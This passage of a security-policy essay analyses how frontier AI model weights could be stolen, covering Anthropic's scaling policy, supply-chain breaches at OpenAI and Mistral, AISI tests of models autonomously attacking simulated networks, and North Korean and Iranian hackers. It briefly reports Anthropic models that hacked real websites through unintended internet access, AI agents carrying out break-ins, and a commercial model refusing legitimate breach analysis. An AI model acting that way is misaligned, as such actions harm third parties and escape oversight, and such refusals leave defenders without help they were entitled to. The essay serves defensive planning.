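| Help expert teams to develop new or far more destructive weapons | ASL-4 expected, details to follow | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
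| Greatly speed up AI research | At least ASL-4, against state-level thieves | Research into extreme security; close monitoring of AI development inside the company | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on malicious insiders with the fullest access |

In the second row, Anthropic's stated plan is now ASL-3, even for models that it believes call for something near SL4 across the industry. By its own account, then, the security it promises could fall short of what would keep the risk reliably low. ASL-3 still covers most of the attackers who are likely to be numerous.

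The recommendation in the last row also sets a stricter goal than the security level it names. Anthropic wants developers to show that theft would not make even a team backed by a top-tier state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and says this probably means security at about SL4. But SL4 is not meant to stop the leading states' highest-priority operations, and a model that could transform AI research might justify such an operation.

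Anthropic may be relying partly on diplomacy to close this gap. It says developers should prepare for the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, and that its members need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If the leading states joined such a regime and complied with it, the remaining attackers would mostly be those that partial security can stop.

The company still makes some conditional promises. If it has a significant lead with a model that could transform research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant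 effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

The blogger Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these are hardly commitments, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. That description of the text seems largely right. Readers of the earlier policy could at least check whether Anthropic had met ASL-3 before releasing a model that required it. It is much harder to check whether an argument is "strong", although that standard has the advantage of not tying a developer to a list of controls that may be obsolete by the time it needs them.

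More concrete security goals now appear in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as subject to change. The roadmap's main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. In October 2026, the company added the physical security of data centres to that goal because it is building more of its own. The target is based on the number of improvements made, which is easier to measure than whether a given attacker would fail. The deadline may also be too late, because Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

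Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed or revised targets, includes a project to test how its researchers could work on isolated networks under extreme security. In May 2026, the company postponed the project's first phase by four and a half months so that staff could work on general security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure lost productivity and planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not concentrated on the accompanying physical controls. This is one company's judgement about how to use its own staff, but it supports the view that a developer should fix ordinary weaknesses before preparing for attacks by the most capable states.

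### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic holds several certifications that required outside audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which concern how an organisation manages security in general. Like the design audits and red-teaming described earlier, these audits are evidence that the controls exist and that somebody maintains them, but they are much weaker evidence that a well-funded criminal group would fail to copy the weights.

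Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and its protections against them. Anthropic must seek outside review only if a report covers a model that could transform research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements. About once a year, another outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good, so a company with weak security could still pass.

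Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in governing Anthropic, has also been able to request an outside review. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request one for the August 2026 report, and he thinks it should next time. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information. These evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence if their work includes trying to steal the weights.

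For now, some of the most useful evidence comes from failures that Anthropic itself has disclosed. Its ASL-3 protections also include filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic failed to control use of the models, though nobody stole weights as a result. But the failure began the month Anthropic announced ASL-3 and lasted eleven months, so a published standard is poor evidence that the company has covered every route.

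Zvi also points to a failure of monitoring. During some tests, Anthropic's models had internet access that the company had not intended, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. A developer that plans to catch thieves by watching its outgoing traffic has to know which of its systems can reach the internet, though test environments may be much less closely guarded than the servers that hold the weights.

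### From voluntary policy to law

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy, and that governments have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. It cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. A duty to publish makes it harder for a company to abandon its policy quietly, but it does not oblige the company to stop a particular class of attacker. Two companies can publish similar frameworks and still undertake to stop different attackers.

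Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its scaling policy. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, without those laws' specific thresholds. Changing the policy, as Anthropic did in May 2025, therefore doesn't by itself change the company's legal duties.

In a June proposal for further regulation, Anthropic (2026) suggests defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. The definition covers risks from storing a model as well as from using or deploying it, so poorly guarded weights could count even if the developer never released the model. The proposal also classes any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident", whoever the thief is. A law requiring developers to report such incidents would help show whether partial security works, at least for the thefts that developers notice.

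## Criminal hackers and the help they get from AI

Criminals have broken into several companies that build AI models or supply software to those that do. In the best-documented cases they took source code and login details, and there is no sign they reached a frontier model's weights. Other break-ins may have gone undisclosed, but the known cases give some idea of how far ordinary criminals get and what they do with what they find.

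### From bribed employees to poisoned software

The criminal group Lapsus$, whose other victims included Nvidia, Samsung and Okta, broke into Microsoft in March 2022. According to CPO Magazine's *Lapsus$ Hackers Accessed and Published Source Code for Microsoft Bing*, the group published 9 gigabytes of source code and claimed to have taken the code for Bing, Bing Maps and the voice assistant Cortana. Microsoft confirmed that the group had compromised a single account with limited access, and said it does not rely on keeping its code secret.

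Lapsus$ mostly got into companies through their people. It bought stolen passwords, paid employees and suppliers' staff to approve its logins, and persuaded help desks to reset accounts. Krebs on Security (2022), a website that covers cybercrime, warned companies not to dismiss the group as immature and fame-seeking. However, the group announced its theft from Microsoft while it was still going on, which helped Microsoft's staff, who were already investigating the account, cut it off partway. A thief who needs days to copy two terabytes of weights would risk being stopped the same way by announcing the theft early.

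In 2026 criminals also found a way in through software packages, the ready-made code that programmers download from public collections, often automatically. If criminals slip malicious code into a popular package, that code runs on the machines of everyone who installs the package, including at companies the criminals might never have got into directly.

In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP infected TanStack, a free set of tools for building user interfaces, with malware. Хакер's *Код червя Shai-Hulud опубликовали на GitHub* (2026) reports that the group used the project's own publishing system, so the infected versions carried valid signatures and looked genuine. Security firms counted between 160 and more than 400 infected packages as the attack spread to other projects. The malware searched each machine for passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services.

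The hacking group TeamPCP broke into Mistral, a French AI developer, through one programmer's device, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026). TeamPCP said it had taken about 5 gigabytes of internal code for training, adapting and running models. It also infected some of the packages that Mistral publishes for other programmers. Mistral said that the stolen code was not part of its core repositories and that the hackers had not compromised its research and testing environments.

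At OpenAI, the malware ran on two employees' devices. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) says the thieves took a small number of login credentials from internal code repositories and nothing else. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an OpenAI app is genuine, which the company then began replacing. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its production systems or intellectual property, which would presumably include the weights. OpenAI was already introducing settings that would have blocked the malicious package, but these two devices had not yet received them.

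In October, another attacker broke into LiteLLM, a tool that many AI developers use. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the break-in to a key in a file that the company had accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file but did not cancel the key. The attacker used it to take control of the project's code and release a malicious version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available.

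The size of the stolen files suggests that neither Lapsus$ nor TeamPCP had a frontier model. Even compressed to a hundredth of its size, the two-terabyte model in the earlier example would fill 20 gigabytes, more than twice what Lapsus$ published and four times what TeamPCP claimed to have. But a thief can learn from stolen code where a company keeps its models, and may be able to use a stolen login to get into the server that holds them. The claim that this did not happen at Mistral or OpenAI comes from the companies themselves.

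One of OpenAI's new settings makes a computer wait before it installs a newly published package. A one-day wait would have kept out the malicious version of LiteLLM, but the same rule also delays urgent repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, so a company that adopts a waiting period has to exempt security fixes.

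Developers' own AI agents carried out some of the year's best-known break-ins, including the one reported in CBS News' *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack* (2026), so those break-ins are not evidence of what criminals can do.

### Why a stolen model is hard to sell

TeamPCP wanted $25,000 for the Mistral files and was open to offers, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. It promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within a week. Lapsus$ was less consistent, extorting some victims but publishing others' data without asking for money.

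Thieves can spend stolen cryptocurrency, and Lapsus$ started out by emptying cryptocurrency accounts. Thieves can also sell customer records and passwords in small lots to many buyers, who can use them right away. A stolen frontier model probably has far fewer buyers. Just loading two terabytes of weights takes 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The buyer also has to trust that the files are complete and genuine, and that the thief won't resell them. A legitimate company would risk prosecution by buying them, and a capable intelligence service might prefer to steal its own copy.

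Ransom looks more promising, because the developer values the weights and might pay a lot to keep them from competitors, though it could never be sure that the thief had deleted every copy. It is hard to estimate what stolen weights would sell for, since no theft had been confirmed as of December 2025. The price of the Mistral files is a poor guide if, as the company says, they were not important. But it suggests that a gang could easily lose money on a serious operation, which in RAND's OC3 class can have a budget of up to $1 million.

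Criminals want to use good models, but they have cheaper ways to get them than stealing the weights. A stolen cloud login can give a criminal access to a recent model at someone else's expense, with no hardware to buy. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the malicious LiteLLM release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's researchers recorded other criminals using stolen keys to pay for AI that searched for more keys.

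A stolen login works only until the owner notices and, unlike a stolen copy of the weights, leaves the developer's safeguards in place. Weights are worth most to a criminal while the newest model can do something that freely available ones can't, and that lead may last only months.

Even without buyers, a theft can do harm, because the thief can easily publish the files. Lapsus$ has published stolen files, and TeamPCP has threatened to. A gang that failed to sell a model and posted it for attention could do more damage than one that sold it to a single discreet buyer.

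### What AI adds to a weak attacker

If AI can replace the skilled people who set RAND's stronger classes of attacker apart, a developer that has prepared only for weak attackers may be underprepared. In June 2024 this looked like a modest problem. An FBI official quoted in FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors’* (2024) said attackers were becoming "at least mildly better" with AI's help, and thought a beginner could reach an intermediate level.

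The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since measured much larger gains in what the models can do by themselves. It tests them on simulated company networks, including one called The Last Ones. That attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps across its attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

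The table adds the later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The run counts for the Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
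| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a weakly defended network in which AISI deliberately planted flaws. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is actively defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once someone had given it access.

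Zero Energy is considerably harder. AISI did not deliberately build a route through it, and the NCSC helped review its design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. RAND's weakest class of attacker, OC1, has several days and up to $1,000. On that budget, a lone amateur could pay for five attempts at an attack that a skilled professional might struggle to carry out.

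That comparison overstates what an amateur can do today. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up put the models further inside the network than AISI had intended. The network's machines had automatic protection but lacked the latest software fixes, and there were no security staff to notice the attack and respond. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security he usually sees.

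Someone who stole Astra's weights could also switch off its safeguards, so the stolen model could help them carry out their next theft.

AISI has also raised its estimate of how fast models are improving at hacking. It measures the length of a task by how long a human expert would take, and tracks the length of task that models can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The estimates are uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the best models now solve nearly all of those.

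Criminals can download open-weight models without stealing anything. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and a 32-step attack, and looked for older closed models with similar scores. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the long attack.

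The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Even when it came out, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models at hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro was much cheaper to use, at about $1.19 for a full attempt at the 32-step attack, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for the closed models AISI compared them with. Neither model's safeguards hindered the tests much.

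Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. That may be too soon, since AISI warned that its July result does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, in which a newer Chinese model beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the American leaders. Even so, a developer planning its security several years ahead should probably assume that ordinary criminals will have something like Astra.

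Criminals already use weaker models effectively. ARTEX, a free tool that appeared in July 2026, uses AI agents to find and exploit flaws in a network. Its developer said he meant it for authorised security tests. In November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using it around the world since at least August, and that some had gained privileged access in under three hours. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran ARTEX with DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

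The clearest criminal case is in South Korea, where police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The gang had stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. The FBI says the tool lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, but the arrests don't establish how capable these seven would have been without it.

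Other ARTEX figures are weaker evidence about criminals than they look. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* explains that the figure of 2,250 backup service customers, given in some reports, counts attempted logins, not successful ones. Microsoft also blamed that campaign on a group aligned with China rather than an ordinary gang.

TeamPCP seems to have had help from AI too. Researchers found the source code of its malware online, with a message from the group boasting that the program was "vibe coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code from someone's description. Хакер reports that modified versions by others appeared almost at once. The boast may be exaggerated, but the copies show how quickly weaker criminals can adopt a better group's tools.

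AI gives a criminal gang more skill and more working hours, but not an employee's access to the weights, a spy agency's intercepted communications or a way into a guarded building. Even if an AI agent finds flaws very quickly, it could still need days to move two terabytes of weights through a capped connection, although it could also help the gang compress them. Controls that depend least on attackers lacking skill, such as limits built into hardware, should therefore hold up best against gangs that use AI.

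Controls that do depend on it can weaken quickly. In the earlier example of 200 gangs and four independent layers, the chance that at least one gang gets through is about 2 per cent. If AI doubles the attackers' chance of passing each layer, from 10 to 20 per cent, that figure rises to about 27 per cent. The developer would then need six layers to bring it back below 2 per cent. Partial security could still work against these attackers, but it would cost more.

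### Whether defenders gain more

Defenders can use AI as well, and they often get the strongest models first. Defenders have told AISI that recent models made them much better at finding flaws. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders can find and fix flaws before criminals have equally capable models without safeguards. A frontier developer has the longest warning because it has its newest model before release, and it has the engineers and computing power to use that model to look for flaws in its own systems.

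Many defenders have had trouble using the best models, because a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol after many complaints of refusals. Hugging Face had run into the problem while investigating its July break-in. Its AI monitoring had caught the intrusion, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, but a commercial model refused to help analyse the records, so the investigators ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. Open-weight models thus help defenders too, though criminals can download the same ones.

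Defenders may also be slower than attackers to adopt new tools. In his proposal for IFP, an American think tank, Nevo argues that attackers can try a new tool immediately, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and install it on critical systems. He offers no measurements, but the attack on OpenAI is a small example of the problem, since the company had chosen the right protection but two devices had not yet received it. LiteLLM made a more basic mistake when its staff noticed the published key in May and left it working for months. Better AI would not necessarily have prevented that.

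This evidence doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The American officials who spoke in 2024 thought AI gave defenders a clear advantage, but that was long before any model could finish AISI's 32-step attack. AISI's results measure attack without an equally capable defence, and the ARTEX cases count successful attacks but not those that AI helped to prevent. The answer probably also depends on the target. A frontier developer has the money and early access to gain a lot from AI, while the small projects that write the software packages it uses may have neither, and criminals got into Mistral and OpenAI through such a project.

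AISI has said it will build simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. It plans to test models that start outside the network as well as inside. If AISI gave the defenders equally strong models, those tests could begin to show whether a well-run developer can stay ahead of criminals who use AI.

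## Hackers from North Korea, Iran and other mid-tier states

North Korea and Iran are the hardest cases for partial security. Their hackers work for the state, have little to fear from the police at home, and can spend months on one target. SL4 costs far more than SL3. If keeping North Korea out takes SL4, a developer that stops at SL3 has to accept that North Korea might get a dangerous model, which few people would trust it with.

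Each of these states may belong at more than one point on RAND's scale, because it may run many attacks that a good criminal gang could match and occasionally a much better one.

### What North Korea spends and steals

North Korea has had a hacking programme since at least the mid-1990s, according to Al-Monitor's *North Korea behind $1.5 billion crypto theft, FBI says* (2025). Investigators track its groups under names such as TraderTraitor and UNC1069. The fullest public account is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 states that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea. The report links both the hackers and the country's overseas IT workers to organisations under UN sanctions. It also has a chapter on attacks against defence companies, so North Korea doesn't hack only for money.

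Estimates of the programme's cost are poor. RAND cites an alleged $400 million to $800 million, or 10 to 20 per cent of the military budget, but the source is a defector's 2015 interview with the BBC. Even the lower figure would pay for 40 OC4 operations at the maximum budget of $10 million each. An OC5 operation can cost $1 billion, spread over several years.

North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts are better documented. WorldECR's *North Korea stole $2.84b in crypto over 21 months* (2025) reports that the sanctions monitoring team counted at least $1.19 billion stolen in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The US State Department later put the 2025 total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

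A year's thefts could therefore cover the budget of an OC5 operation. But North Korea can't quickly buy the expertise and long-established access that OC5 also requires, and it has other uses for the money. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* describes hacking as a key source of foreign currency for a country under heavy sanctions.

### The Bybit theft and the ordinary ones

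On about 21 February 2025, hackers stole roughly $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames the North Korean group TraderTraitor. Bybit said the attackers exploited its security protocols during a transaction to send the currency to an unknown address. The thieves soon converted some of it to Bitcoin and other currencies and spread it across thousands of addresses.

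The monitoring team values the Bybit theft at $1.4 billion. By that estimate, it accounts for about 85 per cent of what North Korea stole in the first nine months of 2025, and all the other thefts for about $250 million. The Bybit theft was far more profitable than the country's usual operations, so it would be a mistake to judge all North Korean hackers by it.

RAND's scale ranks operations by people, time and budget, so the amount stolen from Bybit doesn't determine where the theft belongs on it. Ten good hackers who found one weak point in an exchange's procedures would be an OC3 team. The theft shows that North Korean hackers can defeat the controls on something its owner had strong reason to guard. It is weaker evidence that they could steal a frontier model, because Bybit's attackers needed only one fraudulent transaction, while somebody copying two terabytes through a capped connection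 has to stay unnoticed for days or weeks. The top of OC3 or the lower part of OC4 seems a fair guess for the Bybit operation.

A single scale also hides differences that matter here. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wrote the taxonomy for developers assessing how people might misuse open-weight models, but it also works for attackers trying to steal weights. North Korea is well organised and has plenty of money and time. It is much less clear how much its hackers know about the inner workings of AI companies, though they could learn.

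### The axios compromise

In spring 2026, North Korean malware ran inside OpenAI after entering through axios, a free software package that programs use to exchange data over the web. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) describe the attack for Google in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*.

The attackers took over an axios maintainer's account. For about three hours on 31 March, two versions of the package secretly installed a second package, which installed a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider control the machine. The backdoor checked for instructions from the attackers every 60 seconds, and could list files and run commands. The installer then tried to delete the evidence. People typically download the more popular of the two versions over 100 million times a week, or about 1.8 million times every three hours on average, but only systems that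 fetched the new release received the malware.

Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that it describes as financially motivated. The backdoor was an updated version of one the group had used before, and the attackers' server had received connections from a VPN address the group had also used. Another group could have copied the backdoor, but the two pieces of evidence together make the attribution fairly strong.

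OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on 10 April, reports that an automated process for signing its Mac apps had downloaded and run the malicious version of Axios. That process had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI, so anyone who copied it could have made malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificate, although it concluded from the order and timing of the steps in the process that the malware had probably not copied it. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

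OpenAI did not name North Korea. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* made the connection by combining the company's disclosure with the experts' attribution of the attack. The attack also hit many other organisations, and nothing OpenAI disclosed suggests that the hackers singled it out.

The cause was a configuration mistake. The signing process identified one of its components by a label that could point to new code, rather than by a fixed version, and it had no waiting period for new packages. The malicious versions were available for only three hours, so a one-day wait would have kept them out. OpenAI then sped up its rollout of waiting periods but had not finished when TeamPCP attacked in May.

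A criminal gang got into the same company by much the same route within weeks, so the axios attack is not proof of exceptional skill. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how feasible different attacks on AI know-how were, the experts gave poisoning software packages high scores for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The axios operation looks like OC3 at most. It also resembles the broad, untargeted state campaigns that Anthropic commits to stopping under its ASL-3 standard.

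Developers have more reason to worry about what could come next, because a patient state can look through thousands of infected machines, notice that one belongs to an AI company, and give it to a better team. Google also warned that hundreds of thousands of stolen passwords and keys might be circulating after this attack and several by TeamPCP, so North Korea might be able to use logins that criminals had stolen. An attacker who starts from a build system still has to get through the separate approvals, restricted interfaces and output limits that guard the weights. SL3 covers some of this threat, since it is designed for attackers who may know of previously unknown flaws, and it calls for security staff who have dealt with advanced, persistent attackers.

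### Remote workers with false identities

North Korea also gets its IT workers hired at foreign technology companies. They use fake identities to get remote jobs, according to Rapid City Post's *North Korea has stolen billions in cryptocurrency and tech firm salaries*. The monitoring team found that the country had sent thousands of IT workers to at least eight countries. Their salaries bring in money for the government, and some of the workers help launder funds.

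RAND lists getting a candidate hired at the target company as one way to steal model weights. This method is unusually cheap for North Korea, because a worker who never steals anything still earns a salary. The government can wait for one of its thousands of workers to be hired by a company with weights worth stealing. That worker also doesn't need to find a buyer, as an ordinary dishonest employee would, because the government can use whatever they copy.

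A worker acting alone would be an OC3 insider. A worker who can pass passwords and network diagrams to a team of state hackers is more dangerous. Together they could reach OC4, and ASL-3 does not cover such a worker.

SL3 controls could work even against a worker whose false identity nobody has noticed. Most jobs at a developer don't give access to the weights. Where one does, restricted interfaces and two-person approval limit what the worker can copy. Two North Korean workers in the same team could approve each other's requests, so it would make sense to require approvers to prove their identity in person and work on site. RAND asks for strict remote-work policies at SL2, and a programme to detect malicious insiders at SL3. At SL4 it adds occasional tests of employees' integrity.

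### Iran, and states that buy their tools

A convincing phishing message, a password from an old breach or an unpatched server may be enough to start an attack on an AI company. If Iranian hackers rely on these methods, a developer at SL3 should stop most of their attacks, because hardware login keys, prompt updates and close monitoring address these weaknesses. Such attacks would count as OC2 or OC3 even though a government ordered them.

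A year-long campaign against one developer, backed by the full resources of an Iranian intelligence service, would probably count as OC4. This rating is less certain than North Korea's because it is based on RAND's general definition rather than a particular Iranian operation. RAND also cites a 2023 US threat assessment, which estimated that multiple foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt critical infrastructure in the United States. A developer that wants to keep states out would therefore need better security than is normal in those industries.

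Governments with few hackers of their own can buy help. The Atlantic Council's *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (2021) divides what an attacker needs into five parts: finding and exploiting flaws, writing malware, controlling infected machines, managing the operation, and training and support. It describes a market made up of governments, criminals and private companies that sell access.

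A mid-tier state may be able to afford attack tools it can't develop itself. RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for a flaw that lets an attacker take control through the Chrome browser. At that price, a state with the OC4 budget of $10 million could buy two or three such flaws and still have most of its budget left for people who know how to use them. Ranking states by their own talent therefore understates what the richer ones could do. A seller might refuse to help attack a major AI company because it could lose other customers worth more than the job, but developers shouldn't count on that.

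A state can also have an advantage when the weights are on its own territory. RAND warns that weights will be much harder for developers to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets. The warning is about organisations based in those countries, but the same problem could arise if an American company put a copy of its model in a data centre there. The local government might be able to send officers into the building or pressure the staff, even if its hackers are not very skilled.

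### Whether they would want the weights

A state that could steal a frontier model might still prefer to steal something else. North Korea's hackers, for example, already have channels for converting stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. They would have trouble selling a model, for the same reasons criminals would, and would need many AI chips to run it themselves.

North Korea's hackers could use a stolen model to steal more money. Suppose an unrestricted frontier model increased their thefts by a tenth, or about $200 million a year at the 2025 rate. If open-weight models caught up after six months, the advantage would be worth about $100 million. A $10 million operation to steal the model would then break even with a 10 per cent chance of success. But if the hackers spent the same amount attacking another large exchange, with the same chance of taking $1.4 billion, the expected return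 would be $140 million. The figures are invented, and few exchanges hold as much as Bybit lost, but the example illustrates how stealing weights could be worthwhile for North Korea without being the best use of a good team.

That could change if exchanges improve their security or closed models pull further ahead of open ones at hacking. North Korea might also steal a model for ransom, and it is better placed than most gangs to collect one because it knows how to launder large sums and its hackers are hard to arrest. Or it might trade a stolen model to another government that wants it. It already trades in weapons, and the UK government notes that the monitoring team's previous report dealt with unlawful military cooperation between North Korea and Russia.

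The weights could also become valuable to North Korea's weapons programmes. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had left targeted state attacks out of ASL-3 because it thought states would gain little from the model. That uncertainty weakens this reason, which applies less to a poorer state with a few gaps in its knowledge than to a leading power.

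An attacker's motive matters most for a developer at SL3. Suppose North Korea has a 10 per cent chance of making a serious attempt on a developer in any year, and that an attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success against SL3 and a 10 per cent chance against SL4. The yearly risk of theft is then 5 per cent at SL3 and 1 per cent at SL4. If the weights became a priority and the chance of an attempt rose to 80 per cent, the risk would be 40 per cent at SL3 and 8 per cent at SL4. A developer that relies on North Korea's preference for stealing cryptocurrency could quickly find its security inadequate, because a government can change its priorities much faster than a developer can upgrade to SL4.

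### Which of them SL3 would stop

The table gives a rough placement. The classes are judgements based on RAND's definitions, and RAND itself did not rate these operations.

| Operation | Likely class | Level that probably stops it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean package attack like the one on axios | OC3 at most | SL3 | Whether a better team takes over afterwards |
| North Korean remote worker acting alone | OC3 | SL3 | Whether the job gives access to the weights |
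| North Korean attempt prepared as carefully as a major theft | Upper OC3 or OC4 | SL4 | How much skill the Bybit theft took |
| Iranian attack using phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws | OC2 or OC3 | SL3 | Whether the hackers would stop at these methods |
| Long Iranian campaign against one developer | OC4 | SL4 | How well Iran's best teams would do against an AI company |
| Attack by a state that buys its tools | OC3 or OC4 | SL3 or SL4 | What it can buy, and who runs the operation |

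SL3 therefore probably stops much of what these states' hackers do from day to day, but it is not a good reason to expect a serious effort by North Korea or Iran to fail. A count of the actors that could steal a model from a developer at SL3 should include both. At SL4, the developer would have a good chance of stopping any single attempt, though a state has the resources to try again after a failure, and few gangs do.

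All of this is quite uncertain. One group attacked thousands of victims at once through axios, and another attacked Bybit, a financial company, but neither attack tested the defences around a frontier model's weights. The threat could be smaller or larger than these attacks suggest. North Korea's hackers may have little idea how to move terabytes out of a guarded data centre, or they may have better teams that investigators have not identified.

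AI makes the lower placements less reliable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) says that cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting strategic effects partly because it is hard to assemble enough experts, and considers how AI agents might change this. The paper is about strategic attacks rather than theft, but stealing weights also takes scarce experts. North Korea managed one theft on the scale of Bybit in 2025. If AI agents could do enough of the skilled work, it might attempt a dozen operations of that quality in a year, and could target an AI developer even if other targets were more attractive.

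## Employees and contractors who take secrets

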